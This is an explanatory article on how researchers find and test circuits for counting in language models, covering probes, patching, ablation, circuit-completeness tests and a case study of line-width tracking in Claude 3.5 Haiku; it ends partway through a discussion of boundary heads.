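# Circuits for counting and abstract concepts in language models: the evidence and its limits

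## What would it mean for a language model to contain a circuit for counting?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody programs in a procedure for counting or adding, so researchers have to discover whatever procedure the trained model uses. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they propose what each part of the network does and test the proposal by interfering with that part.

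Counting is a useful task for studying circuits because the right answer is exact, and adding one word to a list changes it by one. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight chat models, released in 2024 and 2025, how many items were in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 common words. Accuracy ranged from about 30% for the worst model to 89% for the best. Yet when a model answered wrongly, the researchers could usually recover the correct number from inside the model. "The model can count" can therefore mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false.

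### How a transformer processes a list

The models in question are transformers. Take the prompt "[pear, plum, fig, lime, date]", followed by the question of how many items the brackets hold. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks; suppose for simplicity that every word, comma and bracket here is one token. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, and its layers then revise that list step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the list under revision the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds its result back. In each layer,

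new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block.

An attention head copies information between tokens. At a given token, it gives that token and the earlier ones weights that sum to one, then brings in a weighted average of their information. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest score, such as "5", is the model's answer.

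This design makes counting harder than it looks. A person can count fruits one after another, but a transformer processes all the tokens of a layer in parallel. Chang and Bisk (2024) point out in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* that a token can use the results computed at earlier tokens only in the next layer. Averaging also makes counting harder, because a head that attends equally to five identical words outputs the same average as it would for three.

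A hand-built example shows one way round the problem. Suppose a head at the closing bracket spreads its attention evenly over the opening bracket and the words, and ignores the commas. With *n* words, the opening bracket receives 1/(*n* + 1) of the attention, which is one sixth for the five fruits. The head writes that share into the residual stream, and a later MLP block turns "one sixth" into a higher score for "5". Those two components and the connection between them would be a circuit for counting. The circuit would be fragile because the share changes less as the list grows. It falls by 1/42 from 5 words to 6, but by only 1/2,652 from 50 to 51. Whether trained models do anything like this has to be tested.

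### Features and circuits

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that its basic units are features, which correspond to directions in the space of neuron activity, and that weighted connections join features into circuits. Their best-developed example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. They could read a curve-detecting procedure off the connection weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the resulting neurons behaved largely like the originals. They called their general claims speculative and also described neurons that fit this account poorly, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

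Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, starting with toy models of at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and found pairs of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate such a pair with a text in which the name Dursley, split into "D", "urs" and "ley", has already appeared once. One head records at "urs" that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, a head in a later layer finds this record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Rai, Zhou and colleagues also point out that "circuit" first meant a set of connected features, and that later studies extended the word to connected components, such as the attention heads in this example.

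Neither "feature" nor "circuit" has a settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three definitions of "feature" (any function of the input, any interpretable property, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and tentatively adopted the last. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions were still elusive. They added that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so they may not be the natural units of a network. Looser definitions are enough for studies of counting. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents an identifiable property of the input, often as a direction in the residual stream. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

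Most published counting circuits fall short even of that. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that 43 of 784 attention heads, or 5.5%, were markedly important for counting. It described isolating a complete circuit in such models as intractable, because the models are large and backup heads duplicate one another's work. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found where a count is stored and how it changes from item to item, but they also say that a complete circuit is still missing. In this literature, "circuit" often refers to a set of important parts whose wiring is only partly known.

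### Four ways to arrive at five

A correct answer to the fruit question does not reveal which ability produced it. At least four could have.

Chang and Bisk define counting items as the ability to map a number word to the size of the set it describes. Reciting "one, two, three" in order is necessary for counting but not sufficient. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* divides the task into picking out the individual items, representing how many there are, and expressing that quantity as a number word. To count the fruit list, the model would have to treat *pear*, *plum* and the rest as separate items, represent the quantity five in some form, and convert that representation into the token "5".

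Estimating a quantity doesn't involve counting individual items. An estimate rounds to the right answer on a short list but misses on a long one. Models that read images show a similar pattern. In the *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tests, the strongest group of models averaged 94.94% accuracy on pictures of one to four objects, but their accuracy fell to 52.15% as the number rose from 20 to 100, and every model gave answers that were too low above 50. High scores on small sets therefore don't distinguish a true counter from a good estimator.

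Tracking position in a text means measuring how far along one is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break and uses it to predict where the next break will fall. Such a tally measures length regardless of what the text contains, but a model could still use one to answer the fruit question. In any list of one-token words separated by commas, the *k*-th word is token number 2*k* − 1 after the opening bracket. *Date* is the ninth token, so it is word number (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

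Arithmetic on written numerals uses digits already in the text. If the model's written reasoning includes "3 fruits up to fig, 2 after it", the final answer may come from adding 3 and 2, which the model could do equally well without any fruit in the text. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore treat finding the length of a list and computing a sum such as 37 + 86 as different problems.

Changing the list can help show whether the model is counting items or using the position rule. If *passion fruit* replaces *fig*, there are still five items, but *date* is now the tenth token and the position rule gives 5.5. Ait Hou and colleagues ran a test of this type on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, using items made of several words. When the number of items was even, the model gave the item count in roughly 65–78% of cases and the count of space-separated chunks in at most 12.5%, which is evidence against chunk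 counting. When the number of items was odd, its answers shifted toward even numbers that matched neither count. For 11 items, 85% of answers were 12. The model responded to items as units, but it did not count them reliably.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose a model correctly answers 5, and a researcher finds something inside it that correlates with that number. The researcher could make four claims about this finding, each stronger than the one before.

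1. **The count is decodable.** A probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read a quantity off internal states, gives 5 at the end of the list.
2. **The count is causally used.** When researchers alter the internal state so that it stands for 6, the model answers 6.
3. **The same part serves many tasks and formats.** It also works for bullet points, for repeated words in a story, or for a list in French.
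4. **The model has the general concept.** It represents number in a way that covers new cases and extends beyond the sizes on which it was trained.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often claim more than their type of evidence supports. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which correlations do not establish what an intervention would do. Similarly, a successful intervention on the tested prompts does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new prompts. The fruit list shows how these gaps arise.

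The number of fruits is easy to decode from the model's states because the prompt already fixes it. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that the states of a deterministic model hold no information absent from its input; what needs explaining is how the model organises and uses that information. A probe trained on lists like this one could output 5 merely because the state at *date* marks it as the ninth token. The formula (9 + 1)/2 is linear in position, so even the simplest probe can learn it, and the model itself may never do that conversion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that any probe may pick up a property that only accompanies the intended one. In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract properties with high accuracy even when the model's task did not need them. It is safer to infer decodability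 from use, since, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes, a model can use a property only if it is extractable from the model's states.

On the prompts behind the wrong answers that Ait Hou and colleagues collected, their probes still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases, against about 7% for a baseline with shuffled labels, so the count was available even though the output did not follow it. High probe accuracy can also mislead about the form a count takes. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream almost perfectly with a straight-line fit (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), yet they found that the model lays the count out along a curve that twists through six dimensions. To show that the model used the curve, they had to intervene by replacing the state for one count with the average state for another, which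 changed the model's line-breaking.

Such an intervention on the fruit list would establish causal use for that list and others like it, but not what the altered part responds to. If the part tallied commas and added one, it would pass every test on comma-separated fruits but have no commas to count once the fruits were on separate lines. This possibility has some support. When Hasani and colleagues overwrote the state of every comma in a list with the state of the first comma, performance on the correct number fell by 0.75 for lists of one repeated item and by 0.97 for mixed lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reuse across tasks needs its own evidence, which is mixed so far. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku in three smaller models and four other tasks, including bracket depth and position in a table.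 They found curves where the model could work out the quantity from the current token. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent.

A general concept would have to meet further conditions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect several that yield a working definition: a concept is an internal representation that responds to a thing or property in all its forms, responds strongly to little else, plays a causal role in the model's output, and can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough. A representation of five would have to respond to five fruits, five lines of verse and the French word *cinq*, and applying it to a list of four would have to count as a mistake. To test that last condition,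 *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests checking whether pushing an internal state towards the true value corrects a wrong answer.

Number concepts also require what Chang and Bisk call the inductive counting principle: if one number word refers to sets of size *n*, the next word refers to sets of size *n* + 1. They trained small transformers from scratch and tested this principle separately from the ability to reuse counting on a new type of item. In one setting, illustrated with fruit, a model practises counting bananas up to 100 but apples only up to 50, and must then count larger numbers of apples. Some of the two- and four-layer models did so with 100% accuracy, so their counting was not tied to one type of item. In another setting, the models saw the number words in order up to 100 but no set larger than 50. They learned the order of the words, including that 51 follows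 50, but their accuracy on larger sets was zero. Four-layer models did extend their counts after the researchers changed the training format so that a sequence could start from any number, but the position encoding that made this possible varied with the form of counting.

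## How do researchers locate a circuit and test it?

Suppose a model has correctly counted the five fruits and a researcher wants to know which of its parts produced the answer. The researcher would usually first find where in the network the number can be recovered, then alter the states there and see whether the answer changes. If a few components affect it, they become a proposed circuit, which needs its own tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends this order and treats probes mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for causal experiments.

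### Probes and their controls

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many lists, save the internal state at a chosen token and layer, and pair each state with the true count. They fit the probe on some of the lists and score it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W*h* + b),

where *h* is the saved state, W and b are the numbers the researchers fit, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each count from 1 to 10.

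High accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same type of probe to predict it. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which, so they defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

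The real task was to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on this task and 71.2% on the control task, which used meaningless labels, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could learn the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones.

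To create a shuffled-label baseline, researchers permute the labels of the training examples, leave the states and the test labels alone, and train the probe again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this baseline to check that a probe's success depends on the match between labels and states, not just on how common each label is. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes choosing among three labels were 69–91% accurate with the real labels, depending on the model, but averaged 33.2% after shuffling, which is about chance.

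Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether a probe reads the count or just the position of *date* in the fruit list. Either probe would do well with real labels and badly with shuffled ones. To detect such a shortcut, researchers need to compare the probe with a baseline that has access only to the shortcut. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this for letter counting, using a baseline built from properties of the word. On the original version of the task, the probe beat that baseline in only 2 of 16 models.

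A probe may accurately read a quantity that the model never uses. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute the remainder of *a*² + *b* after division by 113. The calculation requires *a*² but not *b*². Linear and nonlinear probes still recovered *b*² with 100% accuracy, because the model's internal state identifies *b*, and each *b* has only one square. A separate causal analysis found no role for *b*² in the model's answers. Low probe accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

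### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no training. It takes W_U, the matrix that turns the model's final state into vocabulary scores, or logits, and applies it to the state at an earlier layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U *h*_ℓ.

Researchers can apply the logit lens at every layer to see where "5" first gets the highest score. Earlier layers may not store information in the format that the last step requires, so the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which researchers fit to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. But this correction can skip over intermediate steps and produce something close to the final answer too early. Barez and colleagues class both lenses as correlational because they decode a state without testing what it does.

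Hasani and colleagues found both lenses too noisy for numbers, so they built a tool called CountScope. It copies a state from the list under study into a placeholder in a minimal counting prompt and takes the model's answer as the reading. If the answer is "4", the copied state can cause the model to say four in the new prompt. Testing whether the model relied on that state when it answered the original question requires an intervention on the original run.

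### Switching a component off

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output, and the choice of replacement makes a large difference. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This can worsen the answer even if the component had nothing to do with counting, because later layers may depend on its usual output. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If every reference list has five items, the average still encodes "five". If the lists range from one item to ten, averaging removes the particular count but keeps the information that the text is a list. Interchange ablation uses the component's output from one other prompt, such as a list of three items, so the replacement is at least a value that the model produces.

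A large drop in accuracy shows that the model's accuracy depended on the component's output on those prompts. It does not show that the component counts, because the component might supply something more general, such as a signal that the answer should be a number. A useful control is to ablate a randomly chosen part of the network of the same size. When Lepori and colleagues ablated a set of neurons they had located in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it became worse at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Ablating random sets of the same size had no such effect. A small drop is harder to interpret, since another component may compensate for the missing one.

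### Moving a state from one run to another

Activation patching tests what a state carries by moving it into a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. On the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris", and the researchers save its internal states.
2. On "The Colosseum is in", it answers "Rome".
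3. The researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its saved output from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run gives "Paris", the transplanted output was enough to change the city. Repeating the third run for every component maps where the relevant information lies. The less each transplant replaces, the more precisely the map can locate that information. Overwriting the entire residual stream at the last token just before the output would change any answer, but it would reveal nothing about how the model reached it.

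Hasani and colleagues measure the effect on a counting answer with a causal influence (CI) score:

CI = ½ [(P(expected answer after patching) − P(expected answer before)) + (P(old answer before) − P(old answer after))].

"Before" and "after" both refer to the run that receives the transplant. The expected answer is the one predicted by the hypothesis under test, which may differ from the count in the source list.

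Take an invented case in which a state from a list of five goes into a run on a list of three, and the hypothesis is that this state determines the answer. Before patching, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.90 and "5" a probability of 0.02. Afterwards it gives "5" 0.70 and "3" 0.10. Then

CI = ½ [(0.70 − 0.02) + (0.90 − 0.10)] = ½ [0.68 + 0.80] = 0.74.

Now suppose that the transplant only disrupts the model. The probability of "3" again falls to 0.10, but "5" stays at 0.02 and the rest goes to other tokens. The score is ½ [0 + 0.80] = 0.40, although "5" has not become more likely. Disruption alone cannot raise the score above 0.5, because the second difference cannot exceed 1. A score of 0.4 is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers report the two differences separately.

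Researchers can also measure the logit difference, which here is the score of "5" minus the score of "3". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that it is 0 for the unpatched run on the list of three and 1 for the run on the list of five. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.92 and "3" a probability of 0.01 on the list of five, the invented cases compare as follows.

| Invented outcome | P("5") | P("3") | CI score | Rescaled logit difference |
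|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of three, before patching | 0.02 | 0.90 | – | 0 |
| Transplant moves the answer to five | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Transplant only disrupts the answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The logit difference also gives some credit for disruption, but it is better than probability at detecting components that work against the right answer. A probability of 0.02 can fall by only 0.02, however strongly a component opposes "5", whereas a logit has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 Small, where one attention head was known to lower the score of the correct name in a sentence-completion task. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so the head's effect on probability, −0.022, was too small to stand out, but its effect on the logit difference was noticeable.

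Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on how they made the second prompt. One common method adds random noise to the key words, and another swaps them for similar words, as with the Colosseum. In a test of factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. They prefer swaps because noise gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data. Swaps are awkward for counting, since a list of five has more tokens than a list of three. Researchers can avoid this by asking only for the number of fruits in a list and replacing two of the fruits with *chair* and *lamp*.

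### Changing one part of a state

A transplanted state may contain information about the last fruit's identity, its position and much else besides the count. To test the count alone, researchers alter only one direction in the state, or a subspace made of several directions.

They can erase the information. If *w* is the direction along which a probe reads the count, then

new *h* = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

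removes everything that lies along *w*. They can also swap it, by copying only the part of the state within the subspace from one run to another. Or they can shift it. Hasani and colleagues average the states at each list position over many kinds of item, subtract the average for position 3 from the average for position 6, and add the difference to the state of a third item. If the model then treats that item as the sixth, the added vector carries the change in count. Checking that other answers stay the same, such as which fruit came first, would show whether the intervention is specific to number.

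Erasure can mislead when one quantity depends on another. In the *a*² + *b* model of Lepori and colleagues, erasing the information about *b*² reduced accuracy, which suggested that the model used it. But *b*² can be computed from *b*, so erasing *b*² also erased *b*, which the model needed. Unchanged accuracy is ambiguous too, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Searching for the right subspace can also produce false positives if the search is too flexible. Barez and colleagues report that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

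A direction that can produce the right answer may not be one that the model normally uses. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took states from a model's written reasoning and patched each into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the patched run gave the correct answer, and used these labels to build a direction for each question. Turning the model's state towards that direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But the directions came from patches already known to yield the right answer to the same question, so they do not show what the model does without intervention. Averaging the directions over a task brought accuracy back to 46%.

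### Tracing the connections

Path patching tests individual connections between components, whereas the interventions described so far identify only the components. It changes what component B receives from component A, while every other component still receives A's original output. Researchers usually work backwards, first finding the components that act directly on the answer and then the components that feed into those.

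A network has too many connections to examine by hand, so researchers have automated the search. One method, ACDC, tests each connection in turn and deletes it if the effect falls below a chosen threshold. A faster one, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (slope of the output measure with respect to the signal) × (signal on the clean prompt − signal on the corrupted prompt).

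Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component using only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the signal. The estimate can be wrong where components interact or respond sharply.

Because a single head or MLP block can do many things, an attribution graph uses learned features instead. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, which represents each block's output as a sum of contributions from a small number of active features. They then run one prompt and calculate how strongly each feature directly affects each later one. In the tool that Barez and colleagues describe, Circuit Tracer, the effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

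A(*s* → *t*) = Σ_ℓ *z*_s × (*r*_t · J_ℓ *w*_s,ℓ).

Here *z*_s is how active the source is, *w*_s,ℓ is what it writes at layer ℓ, J_ℓ describes how that signal travels to the target's layer and token, and *r*_t is the pattern the target responds to. If a feature for "third item" has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the input of a feature for "say 3", the connection's strength is 0.8.

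This kind of attribution graph is easier to read than a network of heads, but it describes only one prompt and a model in which parts of the original have been replaced. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not explain why each head attends where it does. This is a serious limitation for counting. In the hand-built circuit for the fruit list, the count first appears as the share of attention on the opening bracket, and the graph would not show how that share is produced. Researchers therefore have to confirm what they infer from a graph by intervening on the original model.

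### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known tests of a whole circuit. It examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The measure, F, was the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The full model scored 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

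The researchers used path patching, working backwards from the output, to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They left the MLP blocks in place, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads do.

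In the three tests below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of components K removed.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. The two must stay alike after any set K of the circuit's components is removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
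- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every component *v* there is some set K such that removing *v* as well makes a large difference, so |F(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A model might have two routes for counting fruits, one through the commas and one through the words. Either route is enough on its own. A circuit containing only the comma route would be faithful, but it would fail the completeness test, because removing that route leaves the circuit unable to count while the model still counts through the words. A circuit with both routes could still be minimal, since each route becomes essential once the other is removed.

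GPT-2 Small has this type of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, F fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The finished circuit was faithful to within 0.46, retaining 87% of the model's score. Every component passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of that score. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same role, produced only small gaps between circuit and model, but when the researchers searched for the worst set, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful than the full circuit, to within 0.1, but even random removals showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is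 complete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction they could check from the model's outputs alone. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it favor the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

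Researchers still use the task as a test case, and newer work has examined how far its circuits carry over to other sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit that an automatic method found using sentences with two people. The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

### When probes and patching disagree

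*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), a study of counting in images, shows how much the choice of method can matter. The researchers used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model classifies the image from it. They had 1,000 synthetic images of black squares and rectangles, 100 for each count from 1 to 10, and held out a quarter for testing. They trained a 12-layer model on the rest to count the shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test images.

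For the patching experiments, Huang and Chang paired images that differed in the number of objects. In the main example, one image contains objects A and B and the other contains only A. Copying the state of B into the second image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the state of A between the images switched the answer to the count of the source image, in both directions, even though A appears in both images and its state should not alter the count. Copying the CLS token had this effect only in the final layers. They report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

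They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from object patches, background patches and the CLS token at each layer. Compared with the patching results, the probes overestimated causal influence in some cases and underestimated it in others.

| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
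| Object patches, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The case of decodable but unused information is the better established of the two. Part of it follows from the model's design, because after the last layer only the CLS token can affect the answer, however clearly the other tokens represent the count.

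The opposite case, in which a state influences the answer but the probe cannot decode the count from it, depends more on how the two methods were set up. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while the patching experiment with object A required only a shift between 1 and 2, for which a rough indication of quantity may be enough. The probe also had only 750 training images for states of 768 numbers, although this was enough to read the CLS token well. Further patching results suggest that the object patches carry a rough signal. When Huang and Chang copied the state of a rectangle from an image of three objects into an image where the rectangle stood alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

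A failed patch can be hard to interpret, as with the middle-layer CLS token. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention is still adding information from the image patches to this token. Later layers would then overwrite a transplanted count with information about the objects in the receiving image. Researchers could test this explanation only by patching the CLS token and blocking those later additions in the same run.

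## How does a model keep its place in a line or a sentence?

Plain-text emails, scanned articles and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model must predict where each line breaks, which depends on how many characters the line already has. But the model receives only token numbers, and a token may stand for one character or a dozen. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the length of each token to predict when to break the line.

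### A line with room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

Their main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its unfinished third line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters (counting the space before it), so the model should break the line first. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it would bring the line to only 46 characters.

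The passage doesn't state the line-length limit. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. "Aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52, so even a careful reader could not be certain that a line break comes next. The model gave the break a probability of 0.79.

To decide whether to break a line, the model has to estimate how many characters are already in the line, how wide the lines are, how much room is left, and how long the next word will be. An attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt contained features for all of these. Features for the position in the current line and the width of the previous line fed into features for the distance to the limit. The distance features combined with features for the planned word to raise the score of a line break.

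The researchers first tried probes and patching without such a graph, but made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. After learning from the features what to look for, they rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and studied each quantity over many lines. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

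### From token lengths to a character count

Before the first layer, the model's state for each token already reflects the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers (0 and 1) then combine these lengths into a count for the line.

They do so in a way that resembles the hand-built circuit for the fruit list, which read the number of fruits off the share of attention on the opening bracket. Here the previous line break takes the place of the bracket. In a simplified version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, each token in the line takes a fixed share α of a head's attention and the line break keeps the rest. After *j* tokens,

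attention on the line break = 1 − α*j*.

If α is 0.1, the line break has 60% of the attention after four tokens and 50% after five. After ten tokens it has none, so the head's attention no longer changes as the line grows. Several heads can cover a longer line if each starts shifting attention away from the break at a different distance. The researchers found this arrangement in the model.

One head in layer 0 attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output shifts the model's estimate of the character count towards 5–20 and away from 30–80. After about eight tokens, the head no longer attends to the break at all, and its default estimate is 40 characters, or roughly five per token. It lowers this estimate towards 10–35 if the tokens it attends to are shorter than four characters, and raises it if they have five or more. Between these stages, its output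 is a mixture of the two.

The character count therefore starts as an estimate, the number of tokens multiplied by a typical token length, with a correction for unusual tokens. Adding heads improves the estimate. Predictions from the five main heads in layer 0 had an R² of 0.93, and those from eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. The heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure but can also use layer 0's estimate. Even after layer 1, a probe that chose among 150 possible counts had a root mean squared error of 5 characters. This analysis excludes the MLP blocks because attention heads affected the count about four times as much, so the MLP blocks' smaller contribution remains unexplained.

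### Why the count is not on a straight line

The linear probe that predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 read the states after layer 1. It could succeed without the count lying on a straight line, because a linear probe looks for one direction along which the states advance steadily with the count and ignores whatever they do in other directions. Suppose that the state for a count of *c* were

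*h*(*c*) = (cos ω*c*, sin ω*c*, *ac*).

These points form a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Although they are not on a straight line, a probe can recover *c* exactly (R² = 1) by reading the third number and dividing it by *a*.

To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They needed six directions to capture 95% of the variation, whereas a straight line would have needed only one to capture all of it. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three. A curve like this, on which the count alone determines the position, is a count manifold.

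Errors can also be large enough to matter for the task even when R² is high. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, while "Aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one.

Ten learned features together cover the curve, each responding to its own range of counts. At "called", for example, two features were active, with ranges of roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The relative strength of neighbouring features shows where the count lies between them, so ten features can closely reconstruct all 150 averages. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features distinguish high counts less finely than low ones. The researchers found similar ranges when they learned feature sets of different sizes, although some features also depended on line width.

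This division into local features also occurs outside line-breaking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined sparse autoencoders, a common tool for learning features, on concepts such as the days of the week. Individual features reconstructed local patches of a curve, and together they covered the whole curve. A researcher who inspects the features one at a time could find many separate detectors and miss the curve that connects them.

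The model uses a winding curve partly because it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only a few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either a very large range of values or gaps so small that noise would hide them, and giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues illustrated this by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling the others. The points settled into a rippled curve much like the model's.

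Curves can also reflect patterns in the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this regularity arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models, and their predictions also matched large language models. Their explanation covers words that occur in the text, such as the names of months, so character counts, which usually aren't written out, may need a different one.

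### Comparing the count with the width of the line

A curve also lets an attention head compare two counts. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the query encodes the number of characters so far, and the key at an earlier line break encodes the width of the line that ended there.

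If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would multiply them. With a count of 42, a width of 50 would give 2,100 and a width of 80 would give 3,360. The wider line would get the higher score, even though its end is further away.

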